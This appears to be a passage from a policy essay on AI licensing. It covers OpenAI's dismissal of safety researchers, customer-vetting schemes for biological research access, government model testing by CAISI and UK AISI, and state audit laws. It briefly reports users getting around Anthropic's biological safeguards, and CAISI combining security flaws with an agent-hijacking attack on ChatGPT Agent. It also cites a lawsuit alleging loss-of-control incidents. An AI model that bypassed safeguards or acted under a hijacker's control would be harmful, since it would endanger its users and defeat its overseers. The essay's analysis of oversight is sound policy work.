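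OpenAI denies that it fired anyone for raising safety concerns. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said an investigation had found clear violations of its rules on sensitive information. It added that the breach of trust went beyond what the letter described, but that it considered employment matters private. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that the company gave no further details.

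Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the investigation. The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR, but METR was one of the four organizations OpenAI chose in November. Their worry about frightened colleagues is harder to test, because employees who keep quiet leave no record.

The dispute does show a weakness in the November terms. An employee who is not on the approved list cannot report a problem to Apollo without OpenAI finding out. After three dismissals that involved contact with outsiders, even an employee who believed the company's explanation might hesitate to report one.

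A license could reduce the uncertainty for both sides by stating what employees may always tell an inspector and letting them do so confidentially. It could also let the regulator privately review the evidence for any dismissal that followed. The company could still fire someone who gave its model to a competitor, but it would have to prove the leak to the regulator.

### Vetting scientists

Companies' attempts to vet customers are closer to what the prediction company would have to do. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it described a special access program for life science research. Approved organizations could get more detailed information that might help with either medicine or weapons, but the model was still meant to refuse direct help with a weapon. OpenAI said it would consider an applicant's safety and security controls and intended use, and would end access if a customer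 broke the terms.

This already resembles managed access, since a company decides whom to trust and keeps some limits even on those it approves. It also leaves the company to judge applicants who would pay it. A regulator would need to see how many applicants the company had refused, why, and what its approved customers then asked the model.

A 2026 proposal called "know your scientist" is named after the "know your customer" checks that banks use against money laundering. Research institutions would vouch for their own scientists. Software would compare a model's designs with known hazards, and the provider would watch for activity that didn't fit a customer's stated project.

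Using institutions in this way makes sense because a university knows far more about its researchers than an AI company can learn from an identity card. But a university has the same reason as a select agent laboratory to overlook problems in a scientist it values. The approach would also be awkward for independent researchers and new companies, because they have no institution to vouch for them. The provider would still have to monitor customers after approving them, because an honest scientist might let a student use her account. The users who got around Anthropic's biological safeguards are another reason to monitor them.

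Vetting can be expensive even when it works well. Suppose 10,000 scientists apply to the prediction company for fuller access and five of them want to make a weapon. A check that catches 80% of the dangerous applicants and wrongly refuses 2% of the honest ones would turn away four dangerous people and about 200 honest ones. If each honest customer would have paid $50,000 a year, the company would lose about $10 million a year in sales. These figures are invented, but when dangerous applicants are this rare, nearly everyone refused will be honest.

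The company therefore has a strong reason to loosen the check, and its customers would probably support doing so. A quick second review would be a better remedy. If it cleared 90% of the honest applicants whom the first check refused, the company would lose only about $1 million in sales. The regulator could use undercover applicants to make sure the second review did not let everyone through.

### Public testers and state auditors

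A licensing agency would need its own experts, at least enough to judge other people's work. Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), already test advanced models. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with both as voluntary. Their joint work with OpenAI has included attacking the company's safeguards against biological misuse to find weaknesses.

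CAISI's test of ChatGPT Agent, a system that can operate a computer for its user, gives some idea of what government testers can do. In 2025, CAISI staff found two new security flaws. They first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but they later combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the AI agent, and the attack worked about half the time. This account comes from OpenAI, which had little reason to exaggerate its own weaknesses.

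The test required both cybersecurity experts and AI specialists, and its first conclusion was wrong. A licensing agency would likewise need both AI and virology experts, and enough time to recheck results that seemed reassuring. Frequent leadership changes could make such staff harder to keep. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported that CAISI was about to get a new director in April 2026.

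Technical skill would not give either body the powers of a licensing agency. Under a voluntary agreement, the company decides whether government staff may enter and which systems they may test. The prediction company could decline to sign one, or sign and then offer an old version of its model. CAISI could still serve as a licensing agency's laboratory, running the secret tests that determine whether a model needs a license, while another part of government handled inspections and penalties.

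Some states are beginning to replace voluntary review with legal requirements. California passed laws in 2026 on auditors and on the bodies that verify AI systems, and Illinois will require audits from 2028. But if states still let companies choose and pay their auditors, they will have kept the arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat.

ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November, with the state's attorney general alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over records that a voluntary assessor would never see, but usually only after something has gone wrong. An auditor with a legal right to the same records could ask for them every year.
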